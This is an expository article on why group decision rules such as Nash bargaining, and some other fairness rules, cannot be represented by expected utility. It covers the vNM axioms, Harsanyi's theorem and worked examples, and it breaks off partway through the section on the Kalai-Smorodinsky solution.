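# Group preferences that expected utility cannot represent: Nash bargaining and other social choice rules

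## What does it take for a group to maximise expected utility?

Social choice theory is the study of how several people's preferences can combine into one group ranking or decision. Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a single agent should choose when the results are uncertain. The agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome and prefers the option with the higher probability-weighted average. Both theories apply when a group faces risk, for instance when a family picks an investment or two negotiators consider settling a dispute by drawing lots. Even when every member of the group maximises expected utility, several well-known procedures for reaching a fair group decision, including Nash bargaining and majority voting, rank risky options in a way that no assignment of utilities to outcomes can reproduce.

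Early welfare economics hardly dealt with uncertainty. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that uncertainty plays no role in the classical theorems about markets, and that Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, on combining individual rankings into a social one, most naturally concerns alternatives that everyone can describe with certainty. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had meanwhile developed a theory of how a single agent chooses under risk. The economist John Harsanyi extended it to groups in two papers, published in 1953 and 1955. His 1955 theorem connects the question of whether the members maximise expected utility with the question of whether the group does, which are easy to confuse.

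### Lotteries and the axioms

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1. The prizes of a lottery can themselves be lotteries, in which case the laws of probability reduce the whole to a single list. For example, a coin flip between a holiday in Cardiff and a second coin flip, between Cardiff and Amsterdam, is a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam.

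An expected-utility ranking orders lotteries by the formula

$$EU(L) = p_1u(x_1) + p_2u(x_2) + \dots + p_ku(x_k),$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of outcome $x_1$, $u(x_1)$ is its utility, and so on. Each outcome has one utility number, and it keeps that number in every lottery in which it appears.

Which rankings have this form? Von Neumann and Morgenstern's answer uses four conditions, the vNM axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out roughly as follows:

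- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred.

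The arguments that follow rely mainly on independence. Suppose that Ann prefers Cardiff to Bangkok. She names one of the two cities and then rolls a die. If she rolls one to four, she stays at home whichever city she named. If she rolls five or six, she travels to the city she named. The chance of staying at home is the same for both choices, so by independence Ann should still name Cardiff.

That looks harmless, yet the French economist Maurice Allais found in the early 1950s a case in which many people go the other way. The draw is one ticket out of a hundred, and the entries are prizes in dollars:

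| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| L2 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| L3 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| L4 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 is a sure thing, and L3 to L4, because an extra 1% risk of winning nothing seems worth taking when they will probably win nothing anyway. But L1 and L2 have the same prize in the last column, and so do L3 and L4. Without that column, L1 is identical to L3, and L2 to L4. Preferring L2 to L1 means that $0.34\,u(2400)$ is greater than $0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0)$, and preferring L3 to L4 means that it is smaller. No utility function can satisfy both inequalities. Some people do not find these preferences irrational, and decision theorists still disagree about how to interpret them.

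By the vNM theorem, a ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if it orders them by the expected value of some utility function. So if a ranking violates even one axiom, no utility function can represent it this way.

The utilities come from the agent's own preferences among lotteries. Suppose Ann ranks Amsterdam lowest and Cardiff highest, and is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains why averages of these utilities rank lotteries correctly, by replacing each prize with an equally good lottery and multiplying out the probabilities. Suppose Dublin gets utility 1/4 by the same method, and Ann faces a coin flip between Bangkok and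 Dublin. If each city is replaced with the Cardiff-or-Amsterdam lottery that she finds equally good, her overall chance of Cardiff is half of 3/4 plus half of 1/4, which is 1/2. This is also the average of the two cities' utilities.

### Linearity in the probabilities

Expected utility is linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from outcome x to outcome y changes expected utility by 0.01 times $u(y) - u(x)$, regardless of what else is in the lottery and how probable x and y already were. Utility need not be linear in money. An agent whose utility is the square root of a dollar sum values an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing the same as a certain 25 dollars, and still maximises expected utility.

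Because expected utility is linear, the expected utility of a lottery is an average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An average is never higher than the highest number in it, so an expected-utility ranking can never place a lottery above all of its outcomes. It can rank the lottery equal to the best outcome only if every outcome with positive probability is equally good.

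The same conclusion follows from independence, without any utility numbers. Suppose an agent strictly prefers a coin flip between a and b to getting a for sure. Getting a for sure is the same as a coin flip between a and a, so the two lotteries share a half chance of a and differ only in the other half. By independence, the agent prefers b to a. If the agent also strictly prefers the coin flip to getting b for sure, the same reasoning implies that the agent prefers a to b, which is a contradiction. An agent who strictly prefers the coin flip to both of its outcomes therefore violates independence. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) uses this argument against two standard bargaining rules.

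### Why members' utilities do not simply add up

The values of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff on Ann's holiday scale were arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, and the new scale would rank every lottery in the same way. Preferences determine a utility function except for its zero and its unit, which we can choose freely, as we do when we measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

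This freedom is harmless for one person but becomes a problem with two, because nothing in the axioms links Ann's unit of utility to Bob's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who have the same preferences over the holidays and over all lotteries between them. Cardiff may delight one of them and be only the least bad option for the other, yet both would make the same choices among lotteries.

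Adding the members' utilities requires a rate of exchange between them, which has to come from outside the vNM axioms. Suppose option X is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Bob, and option Y is worth 0 to Ann and 0.8 to Bob. The sum favours X. Doubling all of Bob's utilities doesn't change the preferences they represent, but the sum then favours Y, by 1.6 to 1.

### Ex ante Pareto

The ex ante Pareto principle needs no such rate. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state it in its strong form: if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group. The principle depends only on how each member compares the two lotteries, so the choice of scales makes no difference.

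"Ex ante" means before the uncertainty resolves. Suppose outcome a gives Ann utility 4 and Bob 0, b gives Ann 0 and Bob 4, and c gives each of them 1. A coin flip between a and b gives both an expected utility of 2, so both prefer it to c, and by ex ante Pareto the group must prefer it too. An ex post principle would apply to the outcomes after the coin has landed, when the members disagree because the one with 4 prefers the result to c and the one with 0 would rather have c.

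Harsanyi's own proof used only a weaker condition, Pareto indifference, under which the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The strong form implies it, since lotteries that are equally good for everyone are each at least as good as the other. A condition on strict preferences alone is also enough, as *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post on how an AI could act on the combined preferences of many people, shows in a short proof. The proof assumes only that the group prefers whatever every member strictly prefers, and that there is some pair of options, C and D, for which every member strictly prefers C. If all members are indifferent between A and B, then mixing a small chance of C into A and an equal chance of D into B makes everyone prefer the first mixture, so the group prefers it too. This remains true as the chance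 shrinks towards zero, so by continuity the group cannot strictly prefer B to A. The same argument with A and B swapped shows that the group cannot strictly prefer A to B either, so it is indifferent.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if all the members satisfy the vNM axioms, the group satisfies them too, and the group respects Pareto indifference, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, give or take a constant:

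$$u_G(x) = w_0 + w_1u_1(x) + \dots + w_nu_n(x).$$

The weights are the same for every outcome, and therefore for every lottery. But they depend on the members' preferences, so they may change if Ann's preferences change.

According to Peitler and Schlag, Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake, which later writers repaired in a variety of ways. Their own proof needs little more than a table of utilities. Here is a case with two members and four outcomes, which keeps a, b and c from above and adds an outcome d:

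| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Bob | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The row of ones allows for the constant in the formula. The group satisfies the vNM axioms, so it also has a utility for each outcome. Let these be 8 for a, 4 for b and 3 for c, and leave d open for now.

To write the group's first three numbers as a weighted sum, we need a constant $w_0$, a weight $w_1$ for Ann and a weight $w_2$ for Bob such that $w_0 + 4w_1 = 8$, $w_0 + 4w_2 = 4$ and $w_0 + w_1 + w_2 = 3$. The solution is $w_0 = 0$, $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$. The columns for a, b and c are linearly independent (none is a combination of the other two), so the equations would have a solution for any three numbers in place of 8, 4 and 3. With only three outcomes, then, this group's utility would be a weighted sum whether or not we assumed Pareto indifference.

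For both Ann and Bob, the utility of d equals the utility of a plus that of b minus that of c. So a coin flip between a and b gives each of them the same expected utility, 2, as a coin flip between c and d. Since both members are indifferent between the flips, the group must be too. The group's expected utility for the first flip is the average of 8 and 4, which is 6. For the second flip to average 6 as well, with c at 3, d has to be 9. This equals the weighted sum for d, which is twice Ann's 3 plus Bob's 3. If the group's utility for d were 11, it would prefer the second flip even though both members are indifferent.

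The general proof repeats these steps. We drop outcomes whose columns are linear combinations of the others until the remaining columns are linearly independent, then find weights that fit the group's utilities for the remaining outcomes. For each dropped outcome, we write its column as a combination of the remaining ones and move the terms with negative coefficients to the other side of the equation. The row of ones ensures that the coefficients on each side have the same total, so rescaling turns both sides into lotteries. Every member is indifferent between the two lotteries, so by Pareto indifference the group is too, and its utility for the dropped outcome must equal the value given by the weights.

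Pareto indifference alone does not make the weights positive. For example, a group with utilities 0, 0 and 1 for a, b and c also fits the formula, with a constant of 2 and a weight of minus one half for each member. This group ranks c above the coin flip between a and b, although both members prefer the flip. Strong ex ante Pareto makes every weight positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the sum with less algebra, which makes it easier to see what the premises commit a group to. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries, and neither cares for coconuts. A coin toss could assign them fruit in two ways. In the first, heads gives both their favourite fruit and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each has an even chance of their favourite fruit either way, so by ex ante Pareto the two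 are equally good for the group. If the group's utility for a pair of coconuts is set at 0, expected utility then implies that its utility for pleasing both is the sum of its utilities for pleasing Ann alone and pleasing Bob alone. The group therefore cannot care whether its members win and lose together or at each other's expense, and much of the later debate is about whether a group should be free to care about that.

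### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist for any group that meets the conditions, but it does not determine what they are, and different groups with the same members may have different weights. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) observes that the theorem could not single out equal weights without attaching some meaning to the scale of each person's utility. If Ann's weight is 2 and Bob's is 1, doubling Ann's utility numbers makes both weights 1 without changing the group's ranking. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until someone sets the scales, for example by assigning 0 to each member's worst option and 1 to their best.

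Harsanyi took the result as support for utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that vNM utilities are constructed from preferences among lotteries and need not measure well-being, so adding them up need not give total well-being. Greaves replies in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that, before decision theory, talk of amounts of well-being was too indeterminate to pick out a separate quantity that Harsanyi had missed. This dispute does not affect the form of the group's ranking.

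A more serious restriction is that all members must agree on the probabilities. Harsanyi's setting is one of risk, like roulette, where everyone uses the same odds. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that the theorem fails once beliefs differ, as they do about horse races and most of politics. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, report his diagnosis, "spurious unanimity", which the table above can illustrate. Suppose Ann and Bob bet on the weather, with a if it rains and b if it stays dry. Ann is 90% sure of rain and Bob is 90% sure of a dry day. Each expects 3.6 from the bet and prefers it to d, which is worth 3 to both for certain. They both prefer the bet only because they disagree about the weather. If they used the same probability of rain, whatever it was, their expected utilities from the bet would add up to only 4, so at least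 one of them would prefer d.

Relaxing the Pareto principle slightly does not help a group much either. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves an approximate version of Harsanyi's theorem within an expected utility framework, in which small violations of Pareto lead to a rule that is close to a weighted sum. A group that maximises expected utility can therefore rank lotteries very differently from any weighted sum only if it overrides its members' unanimous preferences more than slightly.

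If the members satisfy the vNM axioms and share their probabilities, and the group ranks lotteries by a rule that respects ex ante Pareto but is not a weighted-sum rule, the theorem implies that the group's ranking breaks at least one vNM axiom. The best-known candidate for such a rule is the product of the members' expected gains, which the Nash bargaining solution maximises. If a rule scores every lottery by a continuous formula, as the product does, its ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, so it must break independence.

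## Why can no expected-utility ranking produce the Nash bargaining solution?

The product of the members' gains comes from bargaining theory. When two firms haggle over a price, or a union and an employer over a wage, both sides would rather reach some agreement than none, but they disagree about which one. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked how much each side should expect to gain if both are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. According to Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, economists still commonly assume Nash's answer in applied work on prices between suppliers and their business customers, wages, and the terms that health insurers negotiate with care providers.

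### The bargaining problem and Nash's axioms

A bargaining problem consists of a disagreement point, which gives the members' utilities if they reach no agreement, and a bargaining set, which contains every combination of utilities they can reach by agreeing. Nash sets both disagreement utilities to 0, so that each member's utility measures the gain over no agreement. This fixes the zero of each utility scale, which the vNM axioms leave open, but the unit of each scale can still be chosen freely.

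The members may also agree on a lottery. If they can reach (4, 0) and (0, 4), where the first number is Ann's utility and the second is Bob's, then a coin toss gives them expected utilities of (2, 2), and other odds give every other point on the straight line between the two outcomes. A set that contains the whole line between any two of its points is convex. Nash assumes that bargaining sets are convex because he allows fair deals in which chance determines who benefits.

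Nash then imposes conditions on the point that the two would agree on. His paper numbers only three of them, because the freedom to choose units is already built into the utilities, but later writers usually count four:

- Pareto efficiency: the members do not settle on a point if they can reach another that is better for both.
- Symmetry: if the bargaining set looks the same when the members swap places, they gain equally.
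- Scale invariance: multiplying one member's utilities by a positive constant does not change which option they agree on.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA: if the members would agree on a point in a large set, they agree on the same point in any smaller set that still contains it.

Only one rule satisfies all four. It selects the point in the bargaining set that maximises the Nash product

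$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2),$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the disagreement utilities. On a graph, this is the area of the rectangle with one corner at the disagreement point and the opposite corner at the agreement. Doubling Bob's utilities doubles the product of every option and so leaves their order unchanged, whereas it can change which option has the highest sum.

Nash illustrates the rule with two people, Bill and Jack, who have no money but can barter. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. With the utilities Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, which raises the sum from 17 to 18 but lowers the product to 56.

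Why a product? Nash's proof begins by choosing the units so that the point with the highest product is (1, 1). It follows that no reachable point has utilities that add up to more than 2. If there were one, say $(1+x, 1+y)$ with $x+y$ positive, the members could mix a small probability $t$ of it into (1, 1), and the mixture would have the product

$$(1+tx)(1+ty) = 1 + t(x+y) + t^2xy.$$

For small enough $t$ this product is greater than 1, which contradicts 1 being the highest product. So the whole bargaining set lies on or below the line $u_1+u_2=2$, and we can enclose it in a large square that is symmetric between the members and has one side on that line. In the square, efficiency and symmetry leave only the point (1, 1). If we then remove the added points to get back the original set, the agreement stays at (1, 1) by IIA. Scale invariance then lets us return to the original units.

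### Two different conditions called independence

IIA is easy to confuse with the von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) independence axiom. IIA concerns removing options the members did not choose while leaving the others unchanged, whereas the vNM axiom concerns changing the options themselves by mixing them with a third lottery.

An earlier version of *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler 2023) states a bargaining form of vNM independence separately from IIA. Suppose a rule selects two points from a set. We mix each point, in the same proportion, with the ideal point, where every member gets the most that the set offers them. If we add both mixtures to the set, the axiom requires the rule to select both.

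Suppose the members can reach only (0.5, 0.5), (0.25, 1), (1, 0) and the disagreement point, and cannot use lotteries. The first two points have a product of 0.25, so a rule that maximises the product selects both. The ideal point is (1, 1). Mixing it half and half with each selected point gives (0.75, 0.75), with a product of 0.5625, and (0.625, 1), with a product of 0.625. When we add these mixtures to the options, the rule selects only (0.625, 1). The rule therefore violates independence, but it satisfies IIA because removing options with lower products never changes which one has the highest.

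IIA has critics. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) quotes the economist William Thomson, who asked why the compromise should not move against a member when the options removed are the ones that favoured that member. For example, suppose Ann and Bob share a prize by lottery and can reach any pair of chances that add up to 1. The Nash solution gives each of them one half. If a new rule caps Bob's chance at one half, the Nash solution stays the same, although Bob now gets the most he could, and Ann may feel that the cap should increase her share. Objections like this led to rival solutions, including one by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky. The conflict with expected utility holds whether or not we accept IIA, because the proof uses only efficiency and symmetry.

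### One item and two claimants

Ann and Bob both claim an item that they cannot divide. In outcome $a_1$, Ann gets it and their utilities are (1, 0). In outcome $a_2$, Bob gets it and their utilities are (0, 1). If they cannot agree, neither gets it and both have utility 0.

A lottery that gives the item to Ann with probability $p$ and otherwise to Bob has expected utilities $(p, 1-p)$. The bargaining set is symmetric, so the efficiency and symmetry axioms imply that the members agree on $(0.5, 0.5)$, a fair coin toss. The product formula gives the same answer, since $p(1-p)$ reaches its maximum of 0.25 only at $p = 0.5$.

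Suppose an arbitrator decides for the group by ranking all the lotteries and choosing the top one. The Nash solution selects the coin toss and neither sure outcome, so the toss must rank strictly above both. By the earlier argument about coin flips, no ranking that satisfies independence can do this, because ranking the toss above $a_1$ would put $a_2$ above $a_1$, and ranking it above $a_2$ would put $a_1$ above $a_2$.

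Peitler and Schlag prove the result for the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions together and describe it as well known, with versions going back to the 1960s.

Ann's and Bob's individual preferences both satisfy the vNM axioms. Ann ranks $a_1$ first, the coin toss second and $a_2$ last, with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0. Bob has the opposite ranking, which expected utility can also represent. Only the group ranks the toss above both outcomes. Nash's paper assumes that each bargainer's preferences satisfy independence, and that each bargainer finds any lottery between two equally desirable prospects just as desirable as either one. It does not assume this of the pair, and the pair violates the second condition because it ranks the two ways of handing over the item equally but prefers a coin toss between them.

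### What the proof assumes about choice

A bargaining solution selects lotteries, while an expected-utility ranking orders them, so the proof needs a link between the two. Peitler and Schlag require that the solution selects a lottery if and only if no other lottery ranks above it.

We could require only that the solution select one of the top-ranked options. An expected-utility group can meet this weaker requirement. If it gives $a_1$ and $a_2$ the same utility, every lottery between them has that utility too, so the fair coin is one of many options tied for first place. The group could toss it to break the tie. Peitler accepts that a rational arbitrator may use a coin in this way, as a secondary principle applied after the ranking.

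With this weaker link, expected utility works for a single problem but fails if the same ranking has to apply to several. Let $a_3$ be an outcome in which Ann gets the item and an accessory that doubles her utility, so that the utilities are (2, 0). When the choice is between $a_2$ and $a_3$, the Nash product is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of $a_3$. It is again largest at $p = 1/2$, so the members again agree on a fair coin. That coin toss can be among the top-ranked options only if $a_2$ and $a_3$ have the same utility for the group. The original problem already required $a_1$ and $a_2$ to have the same utility for the group. The group must therefore be indifferent between $a_1$ and $a_3$, which violates strong ex ante Pareto because Ann prefers $a_3$ and Bob is indifferent.

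An expected-utility group that respects Pareto can therefore match Nash's choices only if its ranking changes with the bargaining set and it treats the coin as a tie-breaker. Peitler's definition of a rational bargaining solution allows the ranking to change, since it does not require the same vNM ranking for every set.

### When a coin toss becomes available

So far, lotteries have always been available. Peitler also considers cases where the members cannot use lotteries or the rules forbid them, and compares what a solution selects before and after they become available. His condition, no benefit of randomisation, requires that all outcomes selected without lotteries remain among the solution's selections when lotteries are added. A group with a fixed expected-utility ranking always satisfies this condition, because a lottery's expected utility can equal that of the best available outcome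 but never exceed it.

Suppose a group's two members get utilities of (1, 0.5) from one outcome and (0.5, 1) from another. Both outcomes have a product of 0.5, so a rule that maximises the product selects both. A coin toss between them gives each member an expected utility of 0.75, for a product of 0.5625. If the toss is also allowed, the rule selects only the toss.

The same happens for any pair of outcomes $(1, x)$ and $(x, 1)$ with $x$ less than 1. The coin toss gives both members $(1+x)/2$, and its advantage over the sure outcomes is

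$$\left(\frac{1+x}{2}\right)^2 - x = \left(\frac{1-x}{2}\right)^2.$$

This is always positive, but it shrinks quickly as the members' interests converge, from 0.0625 at $x = 0.5$ to 0.0025 at $x = 0.9$.

This example also answers a doubt that one might have about the indivisible item, where each sure outcome leaves someone with nothing. Here both members gain either way, and the product still favours the toss. In fact it does so whenever two outcomes have the same positive product and the members disagree about which is better. If the outcomes are $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, with $ab = cd = k$, the toss has the product

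$$\frac{(a+c)(b+d)}{4} = \frac{k}{2} + \frac{ad+bc}{4}.$$

The numbers $ad$ and $bc$ are different and multiply to $k^2$, so their sum is greater than $2k$, and the product of the toss is greater than $k$. For the same reason, a convex bargaining set has only one point with the highest product. If there were two, a coin toss between them would have a higher product than either. Nash's rule therefore gives a single answer because of the same property that makes it conflict with independence.

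In the 2023 version of the paper, Peitler characterises relative utilitarianism by six axioms. This rule puts each member's gains on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds them up. The Nash solution satisfies all six axioms except "no benefit of randomisation".

### The ranking that does fit

Although no expected-utility ranking fits the Nash solution, another kind of ranking does. Score each lottery $L$ by multiplying the members' expected gains,

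$$N(L) = (EU_1(L) - d_1)(EU_2(L) - d_2)\cdots(EU_n(L) - d_n),$$

and rank lotteries by this score. Adding the logarithms of the expected gains gives the same order, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

The Nash bargaining solution averages each member's utility over the outcomes before multiplying across the members. Reversing the order, by multiplying the members' gains within each outcome and then averaging, would give an ordinary expected-utility ranking in which the group's utility for an outcome is the product of the gains. That ranking would give the coin toss for the indivisible item a score of 0, because the product is 0 however the coin lands. Taking logarithms does not remove the difference, since the logarithm of an average is generally not the average of the logarithms.

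IIA explains why the Nash solution follows a ranking. Suppose a rule is continuous and Pareto efficient, and selects one point from each convex set. For two members, *Independence of irrelevant alternatives and revealed group preferences* (1991) shows that such a rule maximises some numerical function if and only if it satisfies IIA. With more members, the rule must satisfy a stronger condition, the strong axiom of revealed preference, which excludes cycles in the preferences that its choices reveal.

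Nakada and Nakamura explain how the Nash product follows, using a version of IIA for rules that may select several points. Together with efficiency and continuity, this version guarantees that the rule selects the highest-ranked points in a complete and transitive ranking of utility combinations. By scale invariance, multiplying a member's gains by a constant in every option leaves the ranking unchanged. This multiplication adds a constant to the logarithms of that member's gains, so the ranking of two options can depend only on how much each member's logarithm differs between them. A continuous ranking with this property, in which more for everyone ranks higher, must order options by a weighted sum of the logarithms. If it treats the members alike, the weights are equal, and the order is the same as that given by the Nash product.

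The same paper also argues against this version of IIA. Suppose a group cannot decide between an equitable outcome and an unequal one with a much higher total, so it accepts both. Then a third option becomes available that is better for everyone than the equitable one. It seems reasonable to drop the equitable outcome and keep the unequal one, but the axiom forbids this because it requires the group to keep both or drop both. Nakada and Nakamura weaken the axiom and arrive at rules that leave some options unranked against each other. A group that follows such a rule would violate completeness or transitivity as well. The Nash product satisfies completeness, transitivity and continuity, so independence is the only vNM axiom it violates.

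### Quadratic scores and curved indifference lines

With two members, the score is a quadratic function of the probabilities. If outcome $k$ has probability $p_k$ and gives Ann a gain of $a_k$ and Bob a gain of $b_k$, then

$$N = \Big(\sum_k p_k a_k\Big)\Big(\sum_l p_l b_l\Big) = \sum_k \sum_l p_k\,p_l\,a_k b_l.$$

Each term in an expected-utility formula is one probability multiplied by a utility, but each term here contains two probabilities multiplied together. The terms in which $k$ and $l$ differ multiply Ann's gain in one outcome by Bob's gain in another, even though the two outcomes never happen together. For the outcomes (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the score is $0.5 + 0.25\,p(1-p)$. The first term is the score of either outcome alone, and the second is how much randomising adds to it. With three members the score is cubic in the probabilities, and each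 further member raises the degree by one.

Under expected utility, moving one percentage point of probability from $a_2$ to $a_1$ always changes the score by the same amount. The change in the Nash score depends on the starting probability. For the indivisible item, the Nash score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is Ann's chance of getting the item. Raising her chance from 10% to 11% increases the score by 0.0079, while raising it from 89% to 90% reduces the score by the same amount.

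To see the indifference lines, let there also be some chance that nobody gets the item, an outcome worth 0 to both. The product is then Ann's chance of getting it times Bob's:

| Lottery | Ann gets it | Bob gets it | Nobody gets it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 |
| S | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 |
| T | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| R or T by coin toss | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
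| R or S by coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The group is indifferent between R, S and T. An expected-utility group would find a coin toss between any two of them just as good as each. If we plotted the lotteries with Ann's chance on one axis and Bob's on the other, such a group's equally ranked lotteries would therefore lie on a straight line, and the lines for different ranks would be parallel. Under the Nash product, the lotteries that score 0.16 lie on a curve that runs from R through T to S, bending towards the corner where nobody gets the item. Any mixture of two points on the curve scores more than 0.16. Nash draws such a curve, a rectangular hyperbola, for the bargain between Bill and Jack. The solution is the single point where it touches the bargaining set.

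### Why everyone has to gain

The product makes sense as a ranking only for lotteries from which every member expects to gain. If Ann loses 2 and Bob loses 3, the product is 6, which is higher than the 4 they score when each gains 2. If Ann loses 1 whether Bob gains 2 or 3, the scores are −2 and −3, so the group would prefer the option that is worse for Bob and no better for Ann. If Ann gains nothing, the score is 0 whether Bob gains 1 or 100. Strong ex ante Pareto fails in each of these cases. When all expected gains are positive, raising one without lowering another always raises the product, so strong ex ante Pareto holds.

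This restriction is natural in bargaining because a member who expects to lose can refuse the deal. Society as a whole often has no such fallback. *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Nakamura and Kaneko, 1979) therefore assumes an alternative, called the origin, that is one of the worst possible states for every individual. Nobody can be worse off than at the origin, so we can measure all gains from it.

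The ranking depends on the zero point from which gains are measured. Suppose one option gives Ann and Bob gains of 3 and 1, and another gives them 2 and 2. The products are 3 and 4, so the group prefers the equal option. If Bob's disagreement utility were 4 points lower, his gains would be 5 and 6, the products would be 15 and 12, and the group would prefer the option that favours Ann. The worse fallback weakens Bob's position, as it often does in real negotiations. Under a weighted-sum rule, the same change would add the same constant to every option's score and leave their order unchanged. A group that ranks by the product therefore needs to know what happens if its members fail to agree, or else it must choose another baseline.

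### Geometric rationality

Garrabrant (2022), in a series of online posts, places the Nash product in a larger family. Garrabrant uses the name geometric rationality for techniques that tend to maximise a geometric average, which comes from multiplying numbers and taking a root, where standard theory would use an ordinary one. One of the posts gives a formal definition, meant only as a working version. A ranking of lotteries is geometrically rational if there is a probability distribution $P$ over utility functions, with values in a fixed interval such as 0 to 1, such that the ranking places $M$ at least as high as $L$ exactly when

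$$G_{U\sim P}\,E_{O\sim L}\,U(O) \;\leq\; G_{U\sim P}\,E_{O\sim M}\,U(O).$$

The inner symbol $E$ is the usual expected value, over the outcomes $O$ of a lottery. The outer symbol $G$ is the geometric average over the utility functions. For a group whose members have weights $w_1$ to $w_n$ that add up to 1, each side of the inequality is

$$(EU_1)^{w_1}(EU_2)^{w_2}\cdots(EU_n)^{w_n}.$$

With two members, equal weights and disagreement utilities of 0, the geometric average is the square root of the Nash product, so it ranks lotteries in the same order as the product. If one utility function has all the weight, the average equals that function's expected utility, and the ranking is an expected-utility ranking. Every vNM ranking with utilities in the interval is therefore geometrically rational, but some geometrically rational rankings are not vNM rankings, because they place a lottery above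 all of its outcomes.

The conflict remains when the weights are unequal. If Ann has a weight of two thirds and Bob one third, the best lottery gives Ann the indivisible item with probability two thirds, and this lottery still ranks above giving the item to either of them for certain. A weighted-sum rule with the same weights would give the item to Ann.

Garrabrant's family also includes Kelly betting, a rule for sizing bets that maximises the expected logarithm of the gambler's wealth. Kelly betting is compatible with expected utility because it takes the logarithm of wealth in each outcome before averaging, so the logarithm of wealth serves as the gambler's utility. Nash bargaining takes the logarithm after averaging each member's utility, so its ranking is not linear in the probabilities.

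### Roth's utility of bargaining

*The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining* (Roth, 1978) derives the Nash solution as a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function. This is compatible with the argument above because the preferences belong to one individual, not a group. That individual compares positions in bargaining games, such as being Ann in the dispute over the item or being the buyer in a negotiation over a house. The lotteries are over which position the individual will occupy.

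How much a position is worth to an individual depends on their attitude to strategic risk, the uncertainty that comes from dealing with other players. Someone neutral to strategic risk values being one of $r$ people who must divide one unit of utility at exactly $1/r$. Roth concludes that, for such a person, the utility of a position is the amount the Nash solution assigns to it. The original proof fails with three or more players because the Nash solution violates one of the proof's axioms, but a modified axiom restores the result for individuals neutral to strategic risk.

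Ann values her position in the dispute over the item at 0.5. She values an even chance of that position or one worth 0.1 at 0.3, the average of the two, as independence requires. The group's score violates independence, since it is 0.25 for the coin toss for the item and 0 for either sure outcome, but Roth's utility function does not depend on that score.

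## Which other fairness rules fall outside expected utility?

The Nash product is one of many rules that favour an even spread of expected gains, and most of the others conflict with expected utility for the same reason. We can test them on the indivisible item, which Ann gets with probability $q$ and Bob gets otherwise, so their expected utilities are $(q, 1-q)$. Any rule that ranks the fair coin ($q = 0.5$) above both sure outcomes violates independence. We can also add a compromise that gives each of them a utility of 0.45 for certain, which both like slightly less than the coin.

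The Nash product is an ex ante rule because it is applied to the distribution of the members' expected utilities, before the outcome is known. An ex post rule assigns a score to the distribution of utilities in each possible outcome, then averages the scores, weighted by probability.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, gave four axioms for bargaining between two people that also lead to a unique solution. As Peitler notes, they keep Nash's axioms of efficiency, scale invariance and equal treatment of symmetric members, but replace independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) with monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that no member end up worse off when more agreements become possible but the least and the most that each member could get stay the same.

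To construct the solution, we draw a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. The ideal point is usually out of reach, so we take the last reachable point on the line. There, both members get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

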